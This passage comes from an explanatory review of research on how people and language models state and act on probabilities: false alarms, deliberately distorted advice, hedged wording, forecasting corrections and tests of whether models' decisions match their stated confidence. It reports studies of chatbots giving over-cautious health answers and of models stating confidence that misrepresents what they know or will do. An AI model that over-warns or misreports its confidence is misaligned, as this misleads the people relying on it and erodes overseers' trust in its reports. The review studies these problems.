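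There are also honest ways to make a small risk stand out. LeClerc discusses comparing the risk with its usual level, and gives smoking as an example. By one estimate, a smoker's risk of lung cancer is about 1.25%, which sounds small, but a non-smoker's is 0.22%, so smoking makes the disease almost six times as likely. The comparison can alarm people too much if they hear it alone, so a chatbot that used one should also give the actual probability.

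### Crying wolf

A shaded probability often leads to a false alarm, which may make people ignore the next warning. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested this with another version of the salting task. The penalty was $5,000, so the right threshold was 20%. They set the computer to recommend salt at one of four probability thresholds. The 10% threshold gives the same advice as multiplying the odds by 2.25 and then applying the correct threshold, so it shows what happens when caution is applied to both the probability and the decision.

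LeClerc's dissertation reports the results for 354 participants. The last two columns give the expected cost of their decisions per night.

| Computer recommends salt at | Share of warnings that were false alarms | Advice only | Advice and probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | $1,042 | $997 |

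People who got no advice also had an average cost of $1,084, so the overcautious advice saved nothing on average for those who received it alone. But anyone who had followed its 10% setting every night would have had an expected cost of $962.50, only about $43 more than with the 20% setting. Most of the loss came from people making their own choices instead of following the advice.

Moving the setting from 20% to 30% slightly reduced false alarms but made no significant difference to people's responses. Adding the probability helped at every setting, by $39 to $59 a night. At the correct setting, it also made people more likely to follow the advice. That makes sense, because a warning at 25% should be a false alarm three times out of four. People who see the 25% can tell that the warning was reasonable even if the night stays warm, whereas people who see only "salt the roads" may think the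 computer was wrong.

These were students playing for a few dollars, and the stakes of a tornado warning are much higher. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American casualties from 1986 onwards between places with different false alarm rates. They found, as Simmons explains in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, that a tornado is more likely to kill people where false alarms have been more common than average. The same article reports that forecasters have since raised their threshold for issuing a warning, leading to fewer false alarms but also more missed storms and less time to take cover.

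Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that among residents of the southeastern United States, a county's actual rate of false alarms did not predict whether people took protective action. The actual rate was also not correlated with the rate people thought their county had. Oddly, those who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

Simmons and Sutter use the stronger outcome measure because they count deaths and injuries. But a regression can't show why more people died. Places where tornadoes are hard to forecast may differ in other ways that affect casualties. And if residents don't know their local false alarm rate, it is unclear how it could change what they do. They may still sense that warnings have been unreliable without being able to estimate how often. LeClerc also cites a review of hurricane evacuations in which most people who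 had left home unnecessarily said they would leave again.

The tornado studies suggest that false alarms may lead to deaths, but they don't establish how many a chatbot can give before people stop listening. They also don't show that stronger wording prevents this. As Hurricane Ike approached the Gulf Coast in 2008, officials warned of "certain death", yet 40% of the residents under mandatory evacuation orders stayed. Nobody knows how many would have stayed after a calmer warning.

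### When exaggeration improved the answers

The best experimental support for distorting probabilities comes from *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022). The distortion in that paper makes advice more confident, whichever answer the advice favours, which is the opposite of hedging towards the middle. It also differs from shading for safety because it does not depend on which mistake would do more harm.

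Participants answered 32 two-choice questions. Depending on the task, they identified the period of a painting, recognised a city from a photograph, detected sarcasm in an online comment or guessed someone's income level from census data. They marked their answer and their confidence on a slider, saw the advice on the same slider, and could then change their response. The "AI" advice was actually the average response of earlier participants, which was right 78 to 90% of the time, depending on the task. People working alone were right 64 to 73% of the time, so the advice could generally help them.

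They often didn't listen. In the first round of data, people changed their response after only about half of the advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would change their response, and another to predict by how much. They then searched for the distortion that would lead these simulated people to the best final answers. If p is the original probability of the favoured answer and s is the stated one, the distortion has the form

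ln(s / (1 − s)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β.

A larger α widens differences in confidence, and β sets a minimum level of confidence. With α = 1 and β = 1, the advice never shows less than 73% for the answer it favours, and a confidence of 60% becomes 80%. The best value of β was large, which suggests that people ignored advice unless it sounded fairly sure.

The researchers then tested the distortion on new people, 50 for each task, giving each person either the original or the exaggerated advice. The exaggerated advice increased accuracy and confidence in the right answer on nearly all the tasks. They repeated two of the tasks in Britain, where exaggeration raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The gain in accuracy was statistically significant when they combined the British and American results. People gained most when the advice was most accurate,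 as one would expect if exaggeration worked by getting them to defer to the advice.

This is real evidence that a calibrated number does not always lead to the best human decision, but it gives much less support to cautious shading. With α = 1 and β = 1, a 2% chance that two medicines interact becomes 0.75%, because the formula raises the stated confidence in the favoured answer, which here is "no interaction". Someone like Ben, who already ignores small risks, would be even less likely to call the pharmacist.

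The method also requires a lot of information about its users. Vodrahalli and colleagues used thousands of responses, along with personal details such as age and sex, to learn how people treat advice in these particular tasks. They no longer needed the personal details once they had chosen α and β. In a theoretical example, they show that the best advice for some users is less confident than the evidence supports, because the best advice depends on how much people overrate their own judgement. A developer who misjudged how much users do this would make the answers worse.

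Participants also could not learn that the advice was exaggerated, because nobody told them which answers were right. The study therefore only covers what happens when people take the number at face value. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test experts such as doctors, that people may adapt over time, and that the advice can mislead users. They say the method is not yet suitable for practical use.

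Later researchers still hold that calibration should suit its human users, but they put more weight on measuring how users respond. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) argue that a model should express confidence in a way that leads people to rely on it when they should. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) want models to adapt how they express uncertainty to the person and the setting. Neither aim requires a model to state a false probability. It can tell everyone 2% and explain that figure to one person as "1 in 50" and to another by comparing it with a familiar risk.

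### Confident and hedged words

Chatbots often express confidence in words, and the effect of those words depends on the language. Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. For each question, they saw only the opening of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

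The researchers estimated the danger by multiplying how often people relied on strongly confident openings by how often answers with those openings were wrong. The error rates below are for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model.

| | People relied on confident answers | Confident answers that were wrong | Estimated reliance on a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 66% | 11% | 7% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 9% |
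| German | 62% | 15% | 10% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 12% |

The last column is only a rough estimate, because the error rates come from a different set of questions and people may be more suspicious of some wrong answers than others. The comparison between languages is more informative, since the same people answered in both. They relied less on hedged answers than on confident ones, so hedging works to some extent. But they relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English.

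A likely reason is that Japanese speakers hedge more in ordinary conversation, so listeners learn less from "I think". GPT-4o also hedged more in Japanese, and its users largely discounted the extra hedging. The last column of the first table shows the same pattern, in which people who expect an adjustment reverse it. A developer who tuned a model's hedges on English speakers would get the wrong effect in Japanese.

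People relied on answers with plain openings, such as "The answer is...", even more than on answers with strongly confident ones. So an answer that leaves out any mention of uncertainty may sound more certain than one that expresses high confidence.

Listeners also adjust for how serious the subject is. Ulmer and colleagues review experiments in which people took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. In one experiment, people judged "possible" deafness more likely than "possible" insomnia, even though the two were equally common. One explanation is that people expect speakers to soften bad news, and correct for it. If a doctor or a chatbot has already raised the probability because deafness is worse, these listeners will raise it again.

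## Whether safety-tuned models distort their probabilities

It isn't clear whether chatbots overstate the probability of serious harms. Researchers have mostly measured other faults, such as forecasts that stay too close to 50% and wrong answers that sound certain. To detect shading, they would need questions on which one error is more dangerous than the other, and few studies use them. Few studies also compare a model with a copy that never had safety training, which would be needed to show that the training caused the shading.

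### Forecasts that stay too close to 50%

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) suggested early on, in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, that safety training might distort probabilities. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 models to build a system that searched the news and forecast events, such as whether a SpaceX rocket would lift off by the end of the month. On 914 questions from forecasting websites, the system's Brier score was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the combined forecasts of the sites' human users (lower is better).

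Halawi and colleagues' system rarely gave low probabilities. They report that, on questions from an earlier set where the human crowd was within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100%, the system was 7% more accurate, yet its Brier score was 0.04 worse. A system that said 22% whenever a well-calibrated crowd said 2% would score worse by about that much. They suggest that the system learned to hedge in safety training, but they offer this only as a hypothesis and illustrate it with one example.

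The accuracy figure is odd if it compares the system with the crowd. A well-calibrated crowd that is at least 95% sure is right at least 95% of the time, which leaves no room for a 7% improvement. The shortage of low forecasts is easier to interpret, but it has possible causes other than safety tuning. The system averaged six forecasts after dropping the extremes, and that average is close to zero only if nearly all the forecasts are. The crowd may also have known more, and a forecaster with less evidence should be less sure. Overall, the system was well calibrated, and standard statistical corrections didn't improve it.

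Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, were more confident that language models hedge. Their system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, ran OpenAI's o3 model ten times on each question, with a further model to settle disagreements. It then pushed the result away from 50%. If p is the system's probability and s is the corrected one, the correction is

ln(s / (1 − s)) = √3 × ln(p / (1 − p)).

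Vodrahalli and colleagues used the same kind of formula to make advice sound more confident. This version has the following effect.

| Before the correction | After |
| --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 8% |
| 60% | 67% |
| 85% | 95% |
| 97% | 99.8% |

On questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting test, the correction improved the Brier score of an average of ten forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The forecasts had therefore been too close to 50% on the whole. Alur and colleagues thought the likely cause was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's preferences between answers, but they didn't test this.

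They give examples of o3's written reasoning. Asked whether a swimmer would still hold a world record a month later, o3 listed a few ways he might lose it and concluded, "we shave the probability from 98% to 97%". One of its reasons was that the Paris Olympics were about to begin. A real chance of a new record should lower the probability, so the reduction isn't necessarily hedging, though it looks like it.

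RLHF is a less convincing explanation because human forecasts benefit from nearly the same correction. Alur and colleagues tried it on *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records. The superforecasters' predictions scored best with a multiplier of 1.72, almost identical to the √3 (about 1.73) used for the AI system.

The superforecasters' figures were medians across several people, and combined forecasts often need moving closer to 0% or 100%, whoever makes them. One stray forecast can pull an average towards the middle. If five forecasters say 1% and a sixth says 25%, the average is 5%. A median resists this, but it can still be too cautious when several people each have different evidence for the same conclusion, because all the evidence together can justify more confidence than any of them has alone. The best multiplier for the AI system was 2.27, so it may have hedged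 somewhat more than the people did. RLHF could explain that difference, but it can't explain why both needed correcting.

A year later, the same correction made another system's forecasts slightly worse. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. The Brier score rose by 1.68%, from 0.1517 to about 0.1542. They ran significance tests comparing their own new method with both the raw and corrected forecasts, but didn't test those two against each other, so the increase may be due to chance.

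OpenAI's models may still have been hedging as of GPT-5.1. Yuan and colleagues corrected single forecasts, which are noisy, whereas Alur and colleagues corrected an average of ten. When Yuan and colleagues asked separately for the probability that an event would happen and the probability that it wouldn't, the sum was typically about 22 points away from 100%. Averaging ten runs halved that gap and improved the Brier score by 6.6%. Some noisy forecasts are already too extreme, and pushing them closer to 0% or 100% makes them worse. GPT-5.1 was also told that its score would penalise overconfidence, which might have encouraged hedging.

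The two results show that a developer can't assume a safety-tuned model needs the same correction everywhere. They don't show what safety training does, because o3 and GPT-5.1 had both been through it. They also don't reveal any shading, because ForecastBench's questions are about share prices, sports and elections, where neither answer is generally safer. Checking whether a model's probabilities add up to 100% wouldn't help detect shading, because a model that shades consistently might put the danger at 20% and safety at 80%.

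Correcting for hedging could even make a model less safe, because corrections like the formula Vodrahalli and colleagues used make small dangers look smaller. If a model's 2% is honest, changing it to 0.1% raises the expected Brier score by only 0.0004, so the mistake would be hard to detect from the score. Most of the improvement that Alur and colleagues found came from forecasts of 20 to 40% and 60 to 80%, so their result is little evidence of whether a 2% forecast should have been lower.

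### Wrong answers that sound sure

When nobody asks for a probability, models often show too little doubt. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five models with published weights, including Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They asked each question in full and again without a key detail. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

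Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge such as "I think" or "might". The share ranged from 61% for Gemma 4 to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% versus 40%), but hedging was still a poor guide to which answers to trust. Sadi and colleagues measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is worded less confidently than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. The models' wording scored 0.56, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss.

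When a question lacked the key detail, the models asked for clarification about a third of the time. Otherwise they usually guessed, and 52% of the guesses were wrong. They hedged those wrong guesses barely more often than their wrong answers to complete questions.

The instructions told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which probably discouraged hedging. The raters also counted a plain statement as unhedged, even if it did not sound especially confident. So 75% may be too high for ordinary conversations. Even so, these answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that safety training makes models sound unsure about everything.

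The study also included 50 questions on safety, such as why people should never mix bleach and ammonia. Users who said they were doctors or researchers got safety warnings at least as often as other users. A model can therefore reliably warn people about a known danger without indicating that its own answer may be wrong.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes overconfidence to the later stages of training. It argues that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before they are trained on instructions and human preferences, and that this training makes them less so even when they become more accurate. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so training for a high score rewards guessing. Models are also more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it.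 If the paper is right, later training can make models overconfident, the opposite of what Halawi and colleagues suspected.

Confidence that doesn't vary with difficulty could produce both underconfidence and overconfidence. Suppose a model is always 75% confident, but is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 55% of the time on hard ones. It is underconfident on the easy questions and overconfident on the hard ones. With equal numbers of each, it is perfectly calibrated overall, although its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are more likely to be right.

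*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with a variant that had been through additional RLHF. The variant's calibration error was slightly smaller, at 0.325 instead of 0.365, but its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.591 to 0.498, no better than chance. A user would still be worse off with the variant, because its confidence wouldn't help them tell which answers to check. The study compared only one pair of models, with 200 questions per task, and the extra training was not specifically for safety.

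### Descriptions of risk

The studies above do not establish what a model believes, since a wrong number might come from a wrong credence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) removed most of that doubt by giving the models the probabilities. Nine models were shown sets of 100 simulated risk estimates, with each set clustered around a value between 5% and 95%. For each set, the model had to choose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The estimates were presented as risks of floods, cancer or severe drug reactions, or as chances in gambling, restaurants or sightings of the northern lights.

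On average, all nine models chose phrases that overstated the likelihood, judged against the probabilities experts attach to those phrases. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 overstated it by 1 percentage point, and its typical error in either direction was 8 points. The typical error for most of the others was between 24 and 41 points. Most of these were small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so GPT-5.4 is a better guide to the models people now use.

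The averages combine flood risks, which a cautious model might overstate, with the chances that a bet will pay off, which it would not. They therefore don't show whether the models were being careful or just preferred strong words. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also found no consistent effect of the stakes, but their test might not detect shading. The score measures whether a model picks stronger phrases as the probability rises, so a model that described every flood risk one step too strongly could still score well. Comparing the size and direction of the errors for floods and for restaurants would be a better test.

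When the stakes are high, models may withhold a probability rather than shade it. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite 2025 research by Jackson and others, which found that models were less likely to explain a probability when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious.

The models were much worse at describing how firm an estimate was. They mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", whether the simulated estimates were tightly grouped or spread out. GPT-5.4 did this too, and giving it the exact figures made no difference. So even when a model describes a 5% risk accurately, its wording may not show whether one more piece of evidence could change the estimate.

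### Over-cautious answers about health

Extra caution can harm the people it is meant to protect. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that chatbots' health answers are too cautious for people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Someone who fears a very unlikely illness may respond to "better safe than sorry" by repeatedly checking for symptoms, having needless tests, or cleaning until their skin is damaged. Fear of contamination can also keep people away from a clinic when they need one. Guo and colleagues think developers' worries about legal liability partly explain the caution.

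If they are right, a defender of shading can't treat a wasted phone call as the only harm from an exaggerated risk. In the terms of the pharmacist example, C is larger for an anxious person, and so is the threshold. Raising the stated probability affects anxious people most, and the chatbot usually doesn't know which users are anxious.

The evidence that safety-tuned chatbots distort their probabilities is thin. In August 2025, Guo and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model with 21 questions based on the worries of two co-authors who have or have had OCD. One of these two labelled the answers, and a second person labelled ten of them. Their agreement was moderate overall but no better than chance on whether an answer encouraged "what if" thinking. None of the labels recorded whether a stated risk matched the actual risk, so an answer could be alarming and still give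 the right probability.

An answer can also exaggerate a danger by leaving out how rare it is. Guo and colleagues describe a study by Wong and others of two AI search tools, Google's AI Overview and Perplexity. At most 5% of the tools' answers about the complications of a medical procedure included the fact that these were rare. Such an answer contains no inflated number, so a developer who checked only stated probabilities would miss the exaggeration.

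### Whether safety training is the cause

The closest thing to a causal test starts with one model and changes only its training. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) started with a version of Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023. They trained separate copies to be harmless, helpful or honest, and another copy to be all three. They had only about 60 example conversations for each goal and held back a quarter of them for testing.

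Ouyang and colleagues then gave each copy passages from large American companies' earnings calls and had it judge how the company planned to change its investment spending. They scored the answers from −1 for a substantial decrease to 1 for a substantial increase. The original model's average was 0.124. Training for harmlessness cut it to 0.050, and the combined training to 0.001.

They interpret this as excessive caution that could lead companies to invest too little. But the model had to say what the company planned, not recommend an investment or give a probability, so the score is closest to a belief about the text. "No change" and "no information is provided" both scored zero. If the number of passages in which a model finds a planned increase (scored 0.5) falls from three in ten to one in ten, its average score falls from 0.15 to 0.05. The model may have become more pessimistic, or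 it may just say "no information" more often. The averages moved towards zero but not below it, which looks more like abstention than shading.

Other details are also evidence against an effect specific to safety training. Of the four trained copies, the harmless one had the highest average score, so training for honesty or helpfulness lowered the score at least as much. The copies' scores had almost no correlation with the original model's scores for the same calls (0.015 to 0.071). A model that shaded its answers by a fixed amount would still rank the companies in much the same order, so these copies seem to have been processing the transcripts differently. Training a fifth copy on conversations about gardening would have helped show whether any small set of examples has this effect.

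Ouyang and colleagues have good evidence that training changed the model's decisions. They offered each copy $10 and let it bet any part of the money on a 50% chance of doubling the stake or losing it. The original model bet $6.98 on average, the harmless copy bet $5 every time, and the copy with the combined training bet $1.82. The question gave the probability, so the copies could be more careful without distorting it. The combined training was hard to override, since that copy still bet less than the others when told to love risk. Someone who thinks caution belongs in decisions could approve of the lower bets, but would want users to be able to adjust them.

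Researchers have trouble isolating the effect of safety training when it is part of a larger training programme. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared Meta's Llama 2 before and after it became a chat model. The original was well calibrated on individual wordings of a question, while the chat version's answers depended more on the wording. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) made a similar comparison for numerical forecasts, but notes that Meta's later training combines RLHF, instruction-following, safety filtering and format changes. Meta doesn't release the versions in between, so outside researchers can't tell which step caused a difference.

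Nobody appears to have published a test that isolates the effect of safety training on the probabilities a model gives for harm. A developer could run one by training two copies of a model identically, except that only one is trained on safety examples. Both would then estimate risks whose frequencies are known, such as side effects in large drug trials, along with equally likely events that harm nobody.

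Shading and hedging towards the middle both raise the stated probability of a rare harm, so the test also needs common harms, where hedging would lower it. The harmless events also help distinguish the two, because hedging should change their stated probabilities and shading for safety should not.

Without a second copy to compare, a developer would need another way to find out the model's credence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) uses a method that might help. It searches a model's internal activity for information about whether an answer is correct, and checks whether the stated confidence leaves any of it out. Applied to questions about harm, the same method might show whether a model that states 20% has internal information that points to 2%.

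## Whether models act on the probabilities they state

If a model keeps belief separate from decision, its stated probability stays the same when the stakes change but the evidence doesn't. Its action changes whenever the new stakes move the threshold for acting past that probability. A model that keeps its probability steady but doesn't adjust its action has an estimate with no margin, as HIH did. Recent experiments suggest that many models behave this way, although the numbers they state may not be estimates of the truth at all.

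### Stated confidence when mistakes cost more

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested both requirements with a method they call RiskEval. They gave ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, a set of questions and a scoring rule. The models could answer and state their confidence, or abstain. A correct answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost λ points, where λ ranged from 0 to 100.

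A model whose credence in its answer is c expects to score c − (1 − c)λ by answering. This is at least zero, the score for abstaining, when

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

A model gives up 1 point if it abstains when its answer would have been right, and loses λ points if it answers wrongly. It should therefore abstain if its probability of being wrong is above 1/(1 + λ), which is equivalent to the pharmacist's formula. To answer, it needs at least a 50% chance of being right when the penalty is 1, 91% when it is 10, and 99% when it is 100.

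The average stated confidence hardly moved as the penalty for mistakes rose, whether the questions were very hard expert ones (from a test called Humanity's Last Exam), graduate-level science or school mathematics. On this evidence, the models don't shade their probabilities when a mistake carries a larger penalty. But the penalty only affected the model's score, and a wrong answer would harm nobody. A model might ignore lost points and still exaggerate a risk to a patient. The average would also have stayed steady if a model had inflated every number by the same amount, whatever the penalty.

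Other experiments found less stable numbers. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probabilities of next-day movements in share prices and measured how much profit someone could guarantee by betting against the answers. In one case, a model gave 40% to one range of returns, 38.33% to the neighbouring range, and 81.67% to the two ranges combined. The two parts add to 78.33%, so a person who bought a bet paying $1 on each part and sold a bet paying $1 on the whole would gain about 3 cents whatever happened. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% to 20% of the amount staked across the models.

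For gpt-oss-120b, the most consistent of the 15 models, this profit rose significantly when the user mentioned having about 10% of their savings in the company. Some of its probabilities must therefore have changed, even though the evidence about the shares was the same. But the profit also rose when the user mentioned having had coffee that morning. Irrelevant remarks in general seem to affect the model's answers, and the measure doesn't show whether those answers became more cautious.

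### Decisions when mistakes cost more

The models in RiskEval did much worse on the second requirement. Their rate of abstention barely changed, so they kept answering most questions even when their stated confidence was too low to justify it. On the hard questions, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67%. At that confidence and a penalty of 10, answering would lose 2.63 points on average. For penalties of 10 or more, the model's decisions to answer or abstain matched its stated confidence only 26% of the time.

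Wang and colleagues also told the models to use their confidence to decide, and to abstain if they weren't confident enough. This made almost no difference. However, both versions of the instructions asked the model to "provide your best answer", which some models may have taken as a request to answer regardless. Neither version stated the threshold, so the models also had to work it out themselves.

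The researchers then took the decision away from the models and accepted an answer only if its stated confidence met the threshold λ/(1 + λ). The next table shows the results on the hard questions for penalties of 10 or more. The scores are *normalised utility*, the average points per question divided by 1 + λ, which makes results comparable across penalties. A model that is always wrong scores close to −1.

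| | Average stated confidence | Model decides | External threshold decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.775 | −0.462 |

Using a one-line threshold rule on stated confidence to decide when to answer worked better than leaving that decision to the models. But abstaining from every question would have scored zero, which is higher than every figure in the table. The threshold can't raise these models' scores to zero because they are badly overconfident, and some of their wrong answers have a stated confidence of 99% or more. On the graduate-level science questions, where GPT-5-mini was much better calibrated, the threshold raised its score from −0.181 to 0.007.

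The rule can also slightly lower an underconfident model's score. GPT-5-nano was nearly always right on school mathematics, but its stated confidence averaged 81%. With high penalties, the threshold made it withhold so many correct answers that its score fell from 0.005 to 0.002.

A model can also act consistently with its stated confidence and still make bad decisions. Judged by its own stated probabilities, Qwen3-Next-Thinking's decisions on the hard questions lost the fewest points of the ten models. But it stated an average confidence of 94%, which made answering look sensible, and it scored −0.790. A developer could make any reckless model consistent in this way by training it to state higher confidence.

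### Bets, searches and challenges

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) compared the confidence of seven models with three actions other than abstaining from a quiz: placing a bet, looking something up, and standing by an answer when a user disputes it. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and smaller open ones.

For the bets, they used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether a leading AI company would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They first asked the model for a probability. In a separate conversation, they gave it the market's probability and up to $100 to bet. If the model's own probability is 60% and the market's is 45%, it should bet on "yes". It should bet the full $100 to maximise its expected money, or about $27 to maximise the expected logarithm of its money, which is a more cautious goal.

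Each model bet on the side its stated probability favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against that side in a majority of cases. The stronger models could calculate which bet to take, since GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly on a fair coin at skewed odds.

Models could reasonably adjust their forecasts toward a market price, because the price is evidence. A forecaster who believes 60% might come down to 50% after learning that the market price is 45%. That would justify a smaller bet on "yes", but not a bet on "no". Small random changes could flip the bet when the forecast and the price are close, though Pal and colleagues report that models also bet against predictions they had made with high confidence.

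The correlation between a model's choice of side under the two goals was around 0.9, so the models weren't betting at random. The models were told to form their own estimate before betting, and that estimate may have differed from the number they had given earlier.

In the second experiment, the models answered 400 trivia questions and could use a search tool they knew to be reliable, but only if they were unsure. Pal and colleagues checked only whether a model searched more often as its confidence fell, without assuming a threshold below which it should search. They measured this with a rank correlation, where +1 would mean perfect agreement. Most correlations were moderate, and a few were about zero. Models often failed to search even when their confidence was close to zero.

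In the third experiment, the user told the model that its answer was wrong. A sensible model should be more willing to change answers it was less confident in. GPT-4o's behavior had a correlation of 0.84 with this pattern, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's had a correlation of only 0.44, no better than that of much smaller models.

Calibration only weakly predicted which models would be consistent. Its correlation with consistency averaged 0.17 across the experiments, compared with 0.51 for task performance. Neither figure is precise, because there were only seven models. Still, a developer who trains a model to state accurate probabilities can't assume that it will act on them.

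### What a diagnosis adds to the number

Judging whether an action fits a probability is hard without knowing the losses, and a model asked to diagnose a patient isn't given any. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) found two tests that work without them. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, asked them to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer.

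The first test is whether the stated probability reflects all the information available to the model that is relevant to the decision. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease and 30 of them have it, so the probability is perfectly calibrated. The model then diagnoses the disease in 20 of these patients, of whom 10 have it, and rules it out in the other 80, of whom 20 have it. The diagnosis separates patients with a 50% risk from patients with a 25% risk, so the model has used information that it left out of its stated probability.

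The second test is whether, as the stated probability of illness rises, the model shifts towards the actions that are more valuable if the patient is ill. Together, the two tests are as strict as possible for someone who sees only the model's answers and doesn't know its losses. A model that passes both behaves the same as some roughly rational agent who believes the stated probabilities.

The researchers applied the tests to two versions of GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The four tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and persistent crying in children, with 200 cases each. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. To see how much the models had left out of their stated probabilities, the researchers measured how much predictions of the patient's condition improved when they used the model's action as well as its probability. Adding the action reduced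 the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama and about 5 to 6% for the other three. On the second test, nine of the 16 combinations clearly moved in the right direction, six gave no clear sign of a violation, and one (Llama on fever) moved in the wrong direction.

This result is more favourable than RiskEval's, but the two don't conflict. Yamin and colleagues kept the task fixed and checked whether a model acted differently on patients it considered more at risk, while Wang and colleagues changed the penalty and checked whether the model's threshold moved. A model can have a fairly consistent threshold and still not move it when the penalty for a mistake becomes a hundred times as large.

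Neither of these medical tests would catch shading. If a model multiplied all its odds by 9, the inflated numbers would stay in the same order and contain the same information, so the model would pass or fail as before. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests couldn't rule out deliberate misreporting.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

All these comparisons treat stated confidence as the model's belief. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, questions that assumption. In the first stage of the experiment, a model answered a question and stated its confidence, with no mention of abstaining. In the second, the model saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it, in which case a user would see it, or to withhold it and reply "I don't know".

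Kumaran measured how well the first-stage confidence predicted whether the answer was correct and whether the model later committed to it. Both measurements use AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. A figure of 0.60 for correctness would mean that, 60% of the time, a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one. A figure of 0.73 for commitment would mean that, 73% of the time, an answer the model later commits to has a higher stated confidence than one it withholds.

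The 0.13 gap in this example is the median Kumaran found for four models that answer without extended reasoning, each tested on two sets of questions. Four reasoning models, tested on up to four sets, had a median gap of 0.16, and the gap was positive in 15 of 16 cases. Kumaran also calculated the gap using the probability that the non-reasoning models assigned internally to the answer they picked. The median was then only 0.02, and this internal probability was better than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones.

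A gap doesn't by itself show that stated confidence differs from belief. Kumaran compares two accounts. On the first, stated confidence is a noisy estimate of whether the answer is correct, and the model withholds answers when the estimate is too low. Confidence would then predict the decision better than it predicts correctness, because the decision depends on the estimate and the estimate can be wrong. On the second, stated confidence also has a separate component, unrelated to correctness, that reflects willingness to commit.

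To test the two accounts, Kumaran took the non-reasoning models' stated confidence and removed the part that their internal answer probability could explain. If the first account were right, the remainder would be noise, predicting neither whether the model withheld its answer nor whether the answer was correct. The remainder did predict withholding, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49. This favours the second account.

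The test may be less decisive than it looks. If a wrong answer is familiar to a model, in whatever sense that is possible, the familiarity could raise the model's stated confidence in the first stage and make it commit in the second. The remainder would then predict commitment but not correctness, even though the model was sincerely reporting a mistaken belief. Kumaran accepts that a subjective estimate can be inaccurate and still count as confidence. The results show that something unrelated to the truth affects both the stated confidence and the decision, but they don't show whether it is an error or a disposition.

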